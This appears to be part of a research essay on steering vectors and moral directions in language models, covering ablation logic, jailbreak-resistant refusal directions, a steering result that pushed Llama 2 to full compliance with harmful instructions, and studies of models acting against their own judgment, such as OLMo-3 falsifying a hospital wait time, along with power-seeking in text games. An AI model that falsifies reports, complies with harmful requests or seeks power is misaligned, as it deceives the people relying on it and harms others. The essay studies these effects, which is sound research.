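Removing a direction may not change the verdict even when the model uses that direction. Suppose the verdict is the larger of m and a backup b, and b is zero unless m is removed, in which case it takes m's usual value. If m is usually 1, removing it raises b to 1 and the verdict stays at 1. If the researcher also holds b at zero, removing m lowers the verdict to 0. On Woodward's account, m is a contributing cause even though removing it has no net effect, because we may vary m while holding fixed the variables on other routes. A failed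 removal like Shi's therefore neither refutes nor supports causation.

Different vectors for the same concept can also do best on different tests. Zou and colleagues built several directions for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is. The direction from a logistic classifier was best at reading utility, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's text. Another direction, built from differences between prompts, did well at reading utility and changing the text, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference between the two class averages did best overall. However, a sentiment classifier scored the changes in the text, so a vector for cheerful tone could have passed that test, as it would in model 2.

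### Four readings of the same results

Those who think moral directions control moral output can cite Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which questionnaire scores rose steadily with steering strength in nearly every case. The reversals in other experiments may come from badly estimated vectors, and steering with a better estimate of the same direction might reverse the effect less often. If Braun is right that one straight direction is too simple for many behaviours, a cause that controls them could still exist, but no fixed vector would match it.

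The view that a moral direction is one input to a general evaluation accounts for more of the results. On this view, steering shifts the average answer because the moral input affects the evaluation, and it shifts neighbouring judgments because they use the same evaluation. The effect reverses on some questions because other considerations change what the moral input does. The small contribution of the moral category in Liga and colleagues' models fits this view. Its weakness is that some set of other inputs could explain almost any result. A more testable version would identify the feature of a question that determines the sign of the effect and use it to predict reversals on new questions.

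The main evidence that the vectors are misnamed is Xu and Sun's finding that heavily overlapping ethical vectors failed to separate, while less similar tone vectors did. Misnaming would also explain why vectors with no moral content in their names can have moral effects. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, its compliance with harmful instructions rose from 0 to 100%, while a sadness direction left it at 0. If a selfishness vector contained the same happiness component, the rise in compliance would look like an effect of selfishness. But finding other content in a vector doesn't rule out that its moral content also has an effect.

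Finally, steering may produce internal states that no text produces, causing later layers to respond in ways they otherwise never would. This explanation best fits effects that require a large dose. In Shi's experiment, effects grew steadily up to a dose of 60 and became irregular beyond it. The explanation is less plausible when small doses work, or when copying activations between ordinary runs also changes the model's verdict.

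These readings are compatible. A vector could carry a real moral input together with a confounder at low steering strength, and work mainly by disrupting the model at high strength.

### From verdicts to conduct

A direction that controls verdicts might still have little influence on what a model does. Zou and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that separated harmful from harmless instructions with more than 90% accuracy, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak (text designed to defeat a model's safety training). Yet the model refused only 65% of harmful instructions with one kind of jailbreak and 16% with another. When Zou and colleagues amplified the direction only where it was already present, the model refused most harmful instructions and still followed the harmless ones. Harmfulness therefore seems to be a contributing cause of refusal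 that other inputs can outweigh.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between judgment and action without steering. Each of its 248 scenarios puts a model under some pressure to do wrong. In one, Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked as an observer, OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should report the true figure. When asked to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgment in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening.

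The model reasoned before judging but chose its action immediately, by giving a single letter, so the gap may partly reflect the lack of reasoning before acting. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was smaller in matched scenarios without the pressure, where the model also reasoned only before judging. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the actions closer to the judgments, but it mostly moved OLMo-3 towards the written rule, even when following the rule would harm someone who was absent.

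The gap also depends on training. Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's instruction tuning has the gap, but Tulu 3, which has the same original weights and different tuning, showed no detectable gap. A vector that changes both judgments and actions in one model may therefore change only judgments in another.

Other studies find similar gaps with other measures. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models picked the option that matched a given value 88.7% of the time, but did worse when told to answer as a person who holds that value. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and found a mismatch that persisted even with explicit reasoning. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's result, since reasoning can narrow a gap without closing it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)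 reports that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

Attempts to change models' behaviour through moral directions go back at least to Zou and colleagues in 2023. They used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a player pursues goals and can lie, harm others or seek power. Its power score adds up measures such as money, influence and well-being (*Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025). Zou and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights to shift the model's hidden states towards or away from immorality and power-seeking, rather than adding a vector while the model played. The table gives averages over 30 games for two sizes of Llama 2.

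| Version | Reward, 7B | Power, 7B | Immorality, 7B | Reward, 13B | Power, 13B | Immorality, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted towards | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| Unchanged | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| Shifted away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Shifting the models away from immorality and power lowered the immorality score by 6.7 points in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger, without reducing reward. Shifting the larger model the other way raised the score by only 1.0. Without margins of error, we can't rule out that a difference of that size is chance. The experiment shows a moral intervention affecting choices over a whole game, but it is weak evidence about ordinary steering vectors, because trained weights can respond differently to different inputs.

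Two later studies of the same games don't steer hidden states either. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* adjusts the agent's choice of actions directly. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models on survey answers that put less weight on a value. Lowering the weight on achievement had the clearest effect on play, probably because the games reward achievement. Lowering the weight on power made some violations rarer and others more common.

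*Persona Vectors in Games* provides the most direct evidence on how steering affects action. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen2.5-7B with an altruism vector in the Dictator Game. The model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and up to $55 at a dose of 3. Negative doses down to −2 made it slightly more selfish, but stronger negative doses made it more generous again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness and altruism may lie along different directions. Since coherence also declined at extreme doses, the model may instead have defaulted to a roughly even split.

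The steered model's words and choices sometimes diverged. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, a dose of 5 tripled the judge model's rating of altruism but increased the amount offered by only half. The mismatch was more serious for a forgiveness vector in the Trust Game, where a player sends money that is tripled and hopes to get some back. After a betrayal, steering towards forgiveness made the model write more about second chances but send less money, often around $30, as a cautious way to rebuild trust. The judge rated these answers as more forgiving, so anyone who scored only the text would have counted the vector as a success, even though it made the model's choices less forgiving.

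The games are short and hypothetical, the results come from one model, and the games don't include a separate moral judgment to compare with each choice. Researchers could make that comparison by adding a moral vector to scenarios like Dana's and scoring the observer's judgment separately from the agent's action. If a small amount of the vector changed the judgment but Dana still entered 29 minutes, the vector would be a cause of the model's moral judgments but have no visible effect on its actions.
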